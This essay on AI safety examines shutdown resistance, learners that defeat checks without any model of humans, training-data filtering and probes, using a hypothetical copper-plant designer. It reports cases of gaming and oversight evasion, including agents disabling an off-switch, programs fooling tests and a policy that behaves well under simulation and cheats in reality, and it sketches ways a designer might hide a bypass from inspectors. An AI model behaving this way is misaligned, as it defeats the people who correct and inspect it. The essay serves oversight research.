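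Clark admits that the claim, with all its conditions attached, is nearly true by definition. I think he is right, but this leaves open how many real systems are settled, a question he calls contested. A system unaware of people need not be settled. The furnace learner might find that explosions are rarer when stops are common, and so allow them. But it cannot treat a stop as evidence that the company wants something other than what the reward measures, so it would miss the corrections that matter most to the neighbours.

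He also distinguishes an incentive to prevent overrides from a prediction that the agent will prevent them. An agent may do better with fewer overrides but have no worthwhile way to reduce them.

### Agents that do not trade a short life for a long one

Clark's subtraction works only if the agent can rank every possible outcome on one scale. He concedes that his argument does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley had already proposed building such agents.

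In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training an agent to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life lasts until shutdown. The agent chooses the life with more paperclips if both last ten steps. If one lasts ten steps and the other twenty, it has no preference, which for Thornley means it chooses at random, however many paperclips either contains.

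This differs from valuing the two lives equally, because then one extra paperclip in either life would make the agent prefer that life. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint for her, but she may still have no preference between it and the pistachio.

In practice an agent is rarely sure how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can either allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

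| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores the chances of early and late shutdown and compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent allows it. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, such agents never give up anything they value merely to change how long they are likely to run.

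The same reasoning reverses the result for the furnace. For any given length of life, the five unrewarded steps only lose rewards. An agent that never completely rules out any length would therefore keep the furnace running, even though removing the cause of interruption is worth 73.6 on the ordinary calculation and carrying on is worth 16.8.

Thornley's condition refers to the length of an agent's life, which is a count of steps, and not to what people want. Training a machine never to resist shutdown is harder in this respect, because somebody has to define resistance. As he points out, an agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user, and telling these apart requires knowledge of people. His proposal could therefore suit a system like STEM AI, whose developers want to keep it ignorant of people.

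It does not stop the agent from blocking a shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines a paperclip maker that builds its factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of its only off button. This is harm by omission, and the agent would have left the button alone if it had been elsewhere. He recommends providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. That should work for a single factory, but an optimizer that covered much of the planet could bury many buttons without intending to.

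The proposal may also make agents less useful. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train learners and language models to vary how long they run by lowering the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that working for longer is often worthwhile. In one simple game, pressing a button adds three steps and brings more coins within reach. An ordinary learner presses it, but an agent trained this way does so only some of the time, however many coins it gives up. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise this drawback, but doubts that it is worth accepting until somebody has shown that agents would otherwise resist shutdown in dangerous situations.

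Thorstad argues that an agent might prefer to keep running and still stop when asked, just as his dog likes eating disgusting things off the pavement but drops them when told to. The request is evidence that people expect something to go badly wrong, and an agent that cares about their wishes has a further reason to comply.

This reply, like his point that language models understand morality, does not apply to systems unaware of people. The furnace learner has never received a request, and its only evidence of a shutdown is that the rewards end.

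### Interruptions a system has never met

A learner would find the 73.6 figure if it could compare both courses of action, but trial and error gives it only a limited chance to do so. A learner that has never been interrupted has no record of lost reward, so it has no reason to prevent interruption. A single permanent shutdown doesn't give it a reason either, because the learner isn't running afterwards. To give it one, training has to include many runs and keep the records of those that ended early.

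The learner also has to come across the remedy. Suppose it chooses among ten actions at each step, and only one sequence of five removes the cause of the interruption. Choosing at random, it would hit on that sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. This might never happen on a real furnace, but in a simulator that ran ten million attempts it would happen about 100 times, and the learner could start to repeat what had worked.

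A learner's response to a kind of interruption it has not met is less certain. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar proved that if a trained agent is equally likely to have picked up any objective that fits its training, it will probably avoid shutdown in some new situations, because more of those objectives favour carrying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these objectives are equally likely, for much the same reason that he rejects counting shuffled rewards. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. That seems right, but by the same reasoning, an agent that has learned to prevent one kind of power failure may apply the same response to another, including one that an operator causes on purpose.

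A planner doesn't need this practice, because it can compare actions in its world model before trying them. But it can plan to prevent interruptions only if the model contains them. If the model contains none, the planner values carrying on at 100 and the five-step detour at 95.1, so it keeps working. The copper designer, as first described, would also keep working, because nothing in its world model can stop the work.

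A model that leaves out people can still include interruptions. An engineer who wants a reliable furnace would give the planner data on how often pumps fail, fuses blow and the power goes off. Shutdowns by the staff might appear in the same records as one more cause of lost production. With a 5 percent interruption rate in its model, the planner could calculate the figures 16.8 and 73.6 on its first day, before losing any rewards. STEM AI would have to know about failures like these to do any useful engineering.

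Like the unaware agent that strips H, such a planner would not foresee how people respond. It would treat the operator as a fault that occurs at a fixed rate, so it would be unprepared for an operator who found the stop button disconnected and looked for another way to shut the furnace down.

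## Cases where systems with no idea of humans defeated human checks

A furnace controller that learns to disconnect its stop button defeats a human check without representing the check or the people behind it. Several small computer programs and a weed that grows in rice fields have defeated human checks in a similar way.

### Programs that stopped copying themselves during the test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works on digital evolution. His "organisms" are programs that copy themselves. Random mutations change the copies, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. The system runs an organism's code faster after it performs certain tasks.

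*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Ofria wanted to stop copying speeds from improving so that he could study how organisms cope with frequent mutations. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then, to Ofria's surprise, began to rise.

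He eventually found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some mutants had code that stopped copying when it received those inputs. They seemed unable to reproduce in the test, so the system let them through. Outside the test, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose, because some organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow in the test. If ten such mutants appeared, the chance that at least one would pass was 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent, and one was enough to start a faster line of descendants.

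Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. These programs had code that responded to certain inputs, but nothing in them represented Ofria or the idea of a test. His own procedure had deleted the competitors that lacked this code.

Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it and favouring those that pass the most tests. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another trial, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then received perfect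 scores. People had written the tests with human programmers in mind, who rarely do either of these things. Researchers changed the tests or blocked the behaviour, and eventually got working repairs.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories about evolving programs from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such programs get past a check.

### A hand between the camera and the object

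The robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind. In this work, a person watches two short clips of a learner's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A program finds a reward function that best explains these choices, the learner practises to raise that reward, and the person compares new clips. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

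The simulated hand was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the raters as if it had taken hold. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

The hand is a less pure example of a system with no idea of humans than Ofria's organisms, because its reward function predicted which clips the raters would prefer. The system therefore contained a very narrow human model. But the system did not need to represent a rater, or the difference between holding something and appearing to hold it. The raters preferred some misleading clips, and the learner only had to repeat whatever had scored well.

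### An off switch in a warehouse without workers

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds from DeepMind, each on a grid of at most ten squares by ten. One represents a robot crossing a warehouse to reach a goal, through a narrow corridor where people often need to turn it off so that it doesn't collide with workers. The grid itself contains no workers. It has an interruption square, which half the time holds the robot in place until the episode ends, and a button elsewhere that disables the interruption.

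The robot loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the length of the direct route as 8 steps and the route through the button as 12. The average rewards follow from these figures.

| Route | Reward if nothing stops the robot | Reward if the interruption stops it | Average |
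|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50 − 8 = 42 | −100 | −29 |
| By way of the button | 50 − 12 = 38 | Cannot happen | 38 |

Leike and colleagues wanted the robot to take the direct route and accept the interruptions. They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly according to the rewards its own actions earn, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted.

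Rainbow's good result depended on which move it recorded during an interruption. The environment replaced the robot's chosen move, left, with a move up, and Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that Rainbow recorded the move up. Had it recorded the move left, going left from that square would often have appeared in its data as getting the robot nowhere, which would have made the button look worthwhile.

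In another test world, a supervisor was present in half the episodes, and the robot lost 30 points for taking a short cut in those episodes but not in the others. Both algorithms learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was absent. For both algorithms, the supervisor was just an input feature that went along with a penalty.

#### What later work found

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference in these results to whether an algorithm is off-policy, but later work corrected that explanation. Langlois and Europe's Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ran four algorithms on the off-switch task and found that being off-policy did not determine which ones disabled the switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, but so did an algorithm that is not off-policy, a version of Sarsa modified much as Orseau and Armstrong had suggested. Ordinary Sarsa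 disabled the switch, as did an evolution strategy, which searches among whole policies for those that earn the most reward.

The two algorithms that left the switch alone did worse on a task in which the robot can drink whisky for a small reward but then moves mostly at random. They drank the whisky because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky.

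Langlois and Everitt also built a task that resembles an audit. A learner chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. Either way, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw for one extra point. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates what it would do, and aborts the real task if the simulated learner exploits the flaw. Completing the real task properly earns 2 points. The table leaves out the one time in ten when the environment sends the learner to the one it didn't choose.

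| Learning method | Place it chooses | What it does in simulation | What it does in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

The evolution strategy arrived at this policy in all 100 training runs. The policy is only a list of actions for three situations, and the search kept it because it earned the most reward. An observer could easily mistake it for the work of a cunning machine that behaves well until it is safe to cheat. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning is arguably preferable here, even though it earns less reward, because its cheating is obvious to the supervisor.

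Current language models know about people, so their resistance to shutdown is poor evidence about systems that don't. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four such models on the DeepMind grids and found that an apparently safe result can also mislead. One model walked straight onto the interruption square and earned a very high safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for something to collect. When the interruption stopped it, the model concluded that the item "must have been picked up."

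### Weeds that look like rice

Barnyard grass can cut rice yields by up to half in tropical and subtropical areas, according to *Dihydrocoumarin Transcriptionally Activates EcIAA9 to Repress Root Growth of Echinochloa crus−galli*. The common form sprawls along the ground and often has red stems. Asian farmers traditionally weeded their paddies by hand and could easily spot and pull up these plants. Plants that happened to grow more upright or have greener stems were more likely to survive and set seed. Over hundreds of generations, this produced a form of barnyard grass that closely resembles young rice.

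In 2019, Longjiang Fan of Zhejiang University and colleagues compared the genomes of this mimic and of ordinary barnyard grass. They found signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes thought to affect the plant's shape. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* reports that the mimic emerged about 1,000 years ago in the Yangtze basin, where the population was growing quickly and farmers may have started to weed more thoroughly. Their weeding selected for the plants they found hardest to spot.

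The mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice region of the United States, although ordinary barnyard grass is a serious weed in the country. Kenneth Olsen, one of Fan's co-authors, speculates that this is because American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand. His explanation fits the rest of the evidence, but nobody has tested it.

Weeds have also evolved resistance to herbicides, which farmers apply season after season. Looking like rice does not protect a plant from a chemical, but some weeds have a mutation in the protein the herbicide targets, so the chemical no longer binds to it well. Others break the chemical down or store it away before it reaches that protein. *Involvement of miRNAs in Metabolic Herbicide Resistance to Bispyribac-Sodium in Echinochloa crus-galli* links resistance in Europe to strict regulations that left farmers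 repeatedly using a shrinking range of herbicides.

Barnyard grass is one of these resistant weeds. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* compares 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 rice-producing countries, and reports several resistance mutations of the first kind in the barnyard grasses. Heap (2026), in the *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database*, counts 548 cases of resistance among all weeds, where a case is one species resisting one of the ways herbicides attack plants. Weeds have evolved resistance to 21 of the 31 known ways.

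If farmers replace hand weeding with herbicides, weeds no longer benefit from resembling rice. In *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, one of the researchers behind the genome study asks whether barnyard grass is now losing its resemblance, and leaves the question open.

Evolution is a search that gets past human checks while unaware of people. It is a clearer example than any of the computer programs because it has no world model, so it cannot represent a farmer, an eye or a chemical.

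### Why repetition was enough

In all these cases, people or their software applied a check many times, and each new round started from whatever had passed the last one. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of this repetition. Suppose one barnyard grass plant in 10,000 looks slightly like rice. Weeders miss half of these lookalikes but only a tenth of the ordinary plants, and every survivor leaves the same number of seeds. The ratio of lookalikes to ordinary plants then grows fivefold each season. Lookalikes are about 5 in 10,000 plants after one season and 61 percent of the barnyard grass after six.

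Weeds that a weeder misses survive to breed, so weeds can evolve to escape notice without predicting what the weeder will see. The same happens more slowly when developers debug a system until its examiners stop finding faults, because the faults they miss remain.

This weakens the protection that ignorance gives the copper designer, which cannot plan to hide a bypass pipe from the inspector. Suppose the company retrained it every night, rewarding it for cheap plants that the inspector had approved. She would reject drawings that showed the bypass on an early sheet, but she would sometimes miss it on a late sheet, and those drawings would earn a large reward. After enough nights, the designer would regularly put the bypass on a late sheet, still without any representation of her. She would get much the same drawing that a deceitful engineer would have given her.

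### Checks that are new or that people change

None of these systems was ready for a check it had not met before. Copying speeds in Ofria's experiment stayed level at first because no organism yet had the code to pass the test. The rice mimic's upright growth did not protect it from herbicides. An engineer who wanted to deceive an inspector could plan for a new inspection and pass it on the first attempt, which a search by trial and error could do only by luck.

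Changing the check therefore usually defeats the old trick. Adding white lines exposed what the robot hand was doing, and new tests led GenProg to real repairs. None of the systems could foresee or prevent these changes. But if the new check also has a gap and runs repeatedly, the change only delays the next trick, as happened when Ofria randomised his inputs and when farmers turned to herbicides. The delay varies enormously. Hand weeding took hundreds of generations to produce the rice mimic, whereas a learner in a fast simulator can make millions of attempts in a short time.

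The copper company could therefore keep a second inspector whose decisions never affect the training. A designer unaware of people could not anticipate what she looks for, and it would not have adapted to her blind spots because it had never trained against her. She could still miss a bypass by chance. This advantage would shrink each time the company adjusted the designer after she rejected a design.

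## Whether a capable system can be kept ignorant of humans

The second inspector protects the company only while the copper designer has no information about her or people like her. Leaving people out of the designer's inputs helps but isn't enough, because people produced nearly everything else the company could put in.

### What a copper plant gives away

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even a task that looks independent of people reveals a little about why people want it done, which they call the problem of implicit human models. Any proper statement of the transit task implies passengers. Puzzles are more abstract, but a large set of them still reveals something about whoever made them, especially if somebody chose them to stand in for problems that people care about.

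This difficulty is worse for STEM AI. Its supporters hope it will produce cures for major illnesses, but to design drugs for people it would need to know human anatomy and, for many diseases, something about the brain.

The copper designer needs much less, but its data would still contain traces of people. Drawings of existing plants show stairs with steps about 18 centimetres high, doors two metres tall and valve wheels about a metre above the floor. A system that learned from enough drawings could infer that something of roughly that size walks through the building and turns the wheels. Price lists include a cost called labour, which rises at night. People also chose the units and the base-ten numerals. Most of this information is about bodies and habits, and very little is about minds.

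The designer could also get information about humans from the computer that runs it. If staff start it each morning and collect the result before they go home, a designer with access to a clock could learn that its runs last about nine hours and never begin at night.

Events that people cause are harder to remove, because engineers may want the system to predict them. Suppose the staff cut the power to one furnace at 5 p.m. every working day. After four weeks, the log contains 20 cuts in 28 days, and the same two consecutive days of each week have none. If the cuts fell on 20 random days, a pattern this regular would appear in about one log in 444,000. The seven-day cycle is also a clue, since nothing in the sky repeats exactly every seven days. The Moon's quarters come closest, at 7.4 days, but they would be out of step with the cuts by several days within two months. In countries that change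 their clocks, the cuts would also shift by an hour relative to the Sun twice a year. The company could delete every date and time from the log, but then the designer could not plan production around the cuts.

### Whether any useful concept is free of people

A reader who commented on the essay thought such leaks were unavoidable, because practically every concept people use, except possibly quantum field theory, is shaped by human concerns. The reader gave the example of a penalty for side effects. A running furnace moves trillions of molecules every second, so a designer who wants to penalise changes has to decide which ones count, and will probably ignore those that make no difference to anyone. The resulting list of important changes contains information about what people value.

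For example, a system could infer from a small penalty for changing the Earth's temperature or sunlight that whoever wrote the penalty cares about staying within a certain range of temperatures.

Another commenter replied that the point of keeping people out is to avoid particular dangers, such as manipulation, so a definition of "free of people" that leaves only fundamental physics is the wrong one. This seems right for the copper plant, where the height of a step doesn't help predict which sheets an inspector will skim. But the first reader also worried that developers who push hard to reduce how much a system models humans may get one that does it less, but in forms that are harder to find.

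### How much a little data could reveal

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a very intelligent observer could work out from almost no data. It is set in a world where the average person is as clever as a gifted person in ours. One night the stars start to change brightness, one star each second, timed so that the pattern makes sense only from Earth. The flickering lasts about seven weeks and delivers 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte.

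Researchers notice that the message almost repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests rows in a grid. They eventually interpret the grid as a picture of a five-dimensional world. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and physicists use them to work out how objects in that world move. To guard against theories that merely fit the existing data, some groups try to predict the last 224 rows of a grid after looking at only the first 32.

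The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim aliens who are running humanity's universe on a computer. People work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick one of them into mixing the contents of vials, which produces tiny machines. For the aliens, all this happens in the three days after they first speak to the people in the simulation. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that people badly underestimate how much a superintelligence could learn from its data. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

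A story cannot show that any machine could do this, but the order of its events is useful. People work out the physics from the first few grids, but they learn about the aliens' psychology only millennia later, when the aliens appear in the picture and clumsily try to teach the word for "rock". People infer from this that the aliens are not very bright, and they use what they already know about evolution to guess how such creatures might think.

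Yudkowsky also describes two limits on what anyone could infer. First, one more bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This still allows a lot of inference, because 20 perfectly chosen bits could pick out one possibility from a million. Second, a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

The second limit helps keep the copper designer ignorant of humans. The 5 p.m. power cut would look the same whether the staff were trusting, suspicious, or had fitted a timer and left. Even a very clever system could not distinguish these possibilities by studying ten thousand more cuts. To learn what fools an inspector, a system needs data that would have been different if she were harder to fool.

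### Facts that language models put back together

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) reports a test of a modest version of this kind of inference in language models. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training on 25,225 examples about five places, named only by labels such as "City 50337". The examples gave distances and compass directions to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single example was enough to identify a place. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. One of the five was Paris, and the models could also answer questions about what people eat there.

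In another task, the models saw the results of individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time with 90 percent confidence. The models usually favored the right answer, so they must have combined many examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, although the two may differ in more than capability. Treutlein and colleagues found this ability to combine examples unreliable even on simple tasks and thought the models of the time were unlikely to use it for anything dangerous.

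GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, which appeared thousands of times in its training data, so the new training only had to connect a label to the city. A system that had never learned about people would have to form the concept before it could connect anything to it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises some later experiments that also depended on what a model had already learned. In one of them, a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century, which it could do only because its earlier training data covered that century.

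A case from 2019 is more worrying, because the model started without the knowledge. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it picked up basic French from stray sentences in some of them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) presents this as a warning about filtering whole documents. A model trained on physics textbooks might learn about humans in the same way, since many of the problems mention people pushing crates up ramps or missing trains.

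### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can also remove a subject from the data before training and measure what the model fails to learn. In the largest such experiment covered here, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to build language models that could not help anyone make a biological weapon. They listed technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

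The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about dangerous biology, they scored no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of the missing material. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

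O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attempt was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. They think the harder part for an attacker would be finding good material. The filtered models could still use information they were given, and they answered well when the researchers included the summary of a relevant paper with each question.

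Rathi and Radford filtered medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases inside them. When only words and phrases were deleted, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were deleted, the fraction was about a thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on medical licensing questions, and one produced the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Both methods worked better in larger models.

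However, larger models also needed proportionally less retraining to catch up. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical research papers, roughly the length of a novel. The much larger figure in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 million tokens, comes from a different test, in which models answered specialist questions about viruses. A model can probably learn to predict the next word of a medical paper well before it can answer such questions.

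Knowledge filtered out of training data can return in other kinds of model too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Further training on those genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had meant to prevent. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

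### From filtered biology to filtered people

Biology is easier to remove from web text than people are. *Deep Ignorance* used a word list to screen documents for biology, and eleven in twelve passed. A similar list for human behaviour would flag nearly every web page, and the pages left would mostly be tables of numbers. Developers therefore cannot make a language model ignorant of people by filtering ordinary training data, because hardly any language would remain.

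Whether filtering works also depends on the kind of knowledge being removed. O'Brien and colleagues noted that filtering had worked for biology, but that other researchers had less success filtering out toxic text, and that those researchers' models were sometimes easier to provoke afterwards. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts that appear in a small number of documents, but not tendencies that a model can show without any precise knowledge. Filtering might therefore remove the way a particular inspector checks drawings. It probably wouldn't remove the knowledge that people get tired, want to be liked and trust a neat diagram, because evidence of this is spread throughout what people write.

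In other respects, knowledge of people should be easier to leave out. The filtered models in these experiments kept their general biology, which helps a great deal in working out the missing parts, whereas metallurgy helps very little in working out psychology. If a copper designer were trained from the beginning on ore samples, furnace readings and equations, its data would contain little about humans, and the methods that worked for medicine might be enough to remove it. But all the filtered language models here were small and weak by current standards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved the questions of when a model can learn a dangerous ability from harmless data and how this changes with scale.

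The successful use of the paper summaries may be the most relevant result for a deployed system. The company will want to send the designer instructions, complaints and corrections, and each message contains some of the information that its developers left out of the training data. Shah expects a sufficiently capable system to look for this information itself, which would make its absence from the training data matter even less.

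### Noticing an opponent and understanding one

A system can learn that something interferes with its work long before it could deceive a person. The table lists four stages for the furnace and the evidence needed for each.

| What the system has worked out | Evidence for it | What it could then do |
|---|---|---|
| The power goes off at 5 p.m. on five days in seven | Dates and times in the log | Finish each batch by 4.45 |
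| The cause changes in response to what the system does | The cuts move to 4 p.m. after it installs a battery | Prepare for the next change |
| The cause acts on certain readings | Cuts follow high readings from the chimney sensor | Clean the gas, or block the sensor |
| The cause has beliefs, which can be false | Many examples of people reading reports and acting on them | Write a misleading report for somebody new |

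Only the last stage requires knowledge of human psychology. The second stage already gives the system an opponent to plan against, even if it never learns that the opponent is a person. Withholding knowledge of psychology would not stop a system at the third stage from keeping the people who watch the chimney sensor from seeing its readings, because it would need to know only that cuts follow high readings.

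The last stage is a much bigger step. The furnace's log records what people did, but many different beliefs could explain the same action. A system could try to learn by experiment, sending the inspector slightly different reports and watching what happened. It would start out much worse at this than a system that had read a million novels, and some of its early attempts would probably alert her. After catching one doctored report, she could stop the experiment, provided she understood what she had caught.

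### Checking that a system does not know

If the system can answer questions, the simplest check is to ask it some. Multiple-choice tests can be misleading, though. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started with, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent. They had to discard every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When they trained models on deliberately false documents about biology, the scores often rose, perhaps because the models had become better at guessing what a biology answer looks like.

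For a system without language, engineers could instead shuffle the dates in the furnace log and see whether its forecasts get worse. Worse forecasts would show that the system was using the calendar. If the forecasts don't get worse, the system may still have learned something about people that doesn't affect this particular forecast. A designer that puts the bypass on a late sheet after many nights of retraining would also look as if it understood the inspector, although it has no representation of her. Catching the late sheet matters more to the company than knowing whether the designer understands her.

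Another approach is to supply a little of the missing knowledge and measure how quickly the system learns the rest. Very quick learning could mean that the system already had the knowledge. Several researchers have therefore argued that a model that learns slowly in many such tests probably lacks the knowledge altogether. The *DETER* result makes quick learning hard to interpret, because that model caught up after a novel's length of text even though its developers had filtered medicine out of its training data. Some medical knowledge may have remained for it to build on, or it may just have been a good learner. Slow learning is also inconclusive, because someone might still find a better way to teach the model.

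A system that understood people well enough might recognise any of these tests and answer as an ignorant system would. The tests would then be least reliable for the systems that knew the most about people.

Looking inside the system avoids some of this. Researchers often use a probe, a simple program trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. Rathi and Radford found that probes could separate medical from non-medical text in their filtered models almost as well as in unfiltered ones. The filtered models had never learned medicine, but text unlike anything in their training produced recognisably different activity. Probes did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A probe that detects "something to do with people" in the copper designer would therefore prove little. Testing whether a probe can separate a careful inspector from a bored one would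 be more informative.

A probe can detect only what somebody thought to look for. A more open search breaks a network's activity into thousands of features and has a language model describe each one. Rathi and Radford did this to label medical text, and they dropped every feature whose description fitted poorly. That was sensible for their purpose, but a search for hidden knowledge of people could drop the feature it was looking for this way, because the designer's concept of whatever cuts the power at five might not match any human word. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have hardly begun to study what ignorance looks like inside a network, so there is little to compare such a feature with.

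The company would also have to repeat its checks. If it retrains the designer on each month's furnace logs and messages, a clean result in January does not cover what the designer has learned by June.

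## How accidental and adversarial failures change with capability

The copper company has to repeat its checks because the designer keeps changing, usually becoming more capable. A more capable designer makes fewer mistakes in each drawing, but whether fewer bad plants get built depends on how the faults arise. Some occur by chance, and others survive only because the inspector misses them.

### Whether the inspector's habits shape the fault

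Suppose two of the designer's drawings contain faults. In one, the furnace lining is too thin because the designer misjudged how fast molten slag erodes brick. In the other, a bypass pipe is on sheet 31 because many nights of retraining on the inspector's approvals led the designer to put it there. If the company had never employed an inspector, the lining would be just as thin, but the bypass would be on whichever sheet was most convenient.

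The thin lining is an accidental failure, one that does not depend on whether anyone is trying to prevent it. The inspector may catch it, but her habits did not influence where the designer went wrong. The bypass is an adversarial failure, one selected because it gets past the checks meant to prevent it. Neither definition requires intent, so it was an adversarial failure when evolved programs stopped copying themselves during a test, although they had no concept of a test.

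### Fewer mistakes per task, more accidents

The number of accidents is the chance of a mistake in each task multiplied by the number of tasks. Say the designer makes a serious mistake in one plant in 1,000, and customers order 1,000 plants a year. On average that is one accident a year. A better version makes a tenth as many mistakes per plant, and because it is better, customers order a hundred times as many plants:

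100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 accidents a year

Accidents rise tenfold even though each customer is ten times safer, because there are a hundred times as many customers. This may still be an improvement if people would otherwise have designed the new plants worse, as when a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous driver.

Capable systems also get longer jobs, which give small errors more chances to occur. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a mistake, a 10-step job goes wrong about 10 percent of the time. If the chance falls to 0.1 percent but the job grows to 1,000 steps, it goes wrong about 63 percent of the time, unless something catches and corrects the mistakes.

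Checks work well against accidents. An inspector who misses one flawed design in 100 would reduce the ten accidents a year to one every ten years. If orders grew another hundredfold, she and her colleagues would still prevent 99 accidents in 100, as long as there were enough of them to read the drawings as carefully and the faults were no harder to see.

### The same check against a search

Now suppose that plants that vent sulphur dioxide are always cheaper than clean ones, and that the company has replaced the inspector with a program that also misses 1 percent of flawed designs. The designer can submit as many designs as it likes, and the company builds the cheapest one that passes. If the designer submits 500 dirty plants, the chance that the program catches all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. So with probability of about 0.993, at least one passes and the company builds a dirty plant.

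Nobody intended to defeat the check. The company wanted cheap copper, the programmer wanted clean air, and the designer has no representation of the company or the programmer.

A second, independent check with the same miss rate makes the search longer without ending it.

| Dirty plants submitted | Chance that one passes a single check | Chance that one passes two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
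| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.3% |

The calculation assumes that each dirty plant has an independent 1 percent chance of being missed. If the program measured sulphur dioxide at the chimney without error, 500 attempts would be no more likely to get a dirty plant past it than one. But a search that learns from its rejections can move towards the designs that came closest to passing, and may then need far fewer than 500 attempts.

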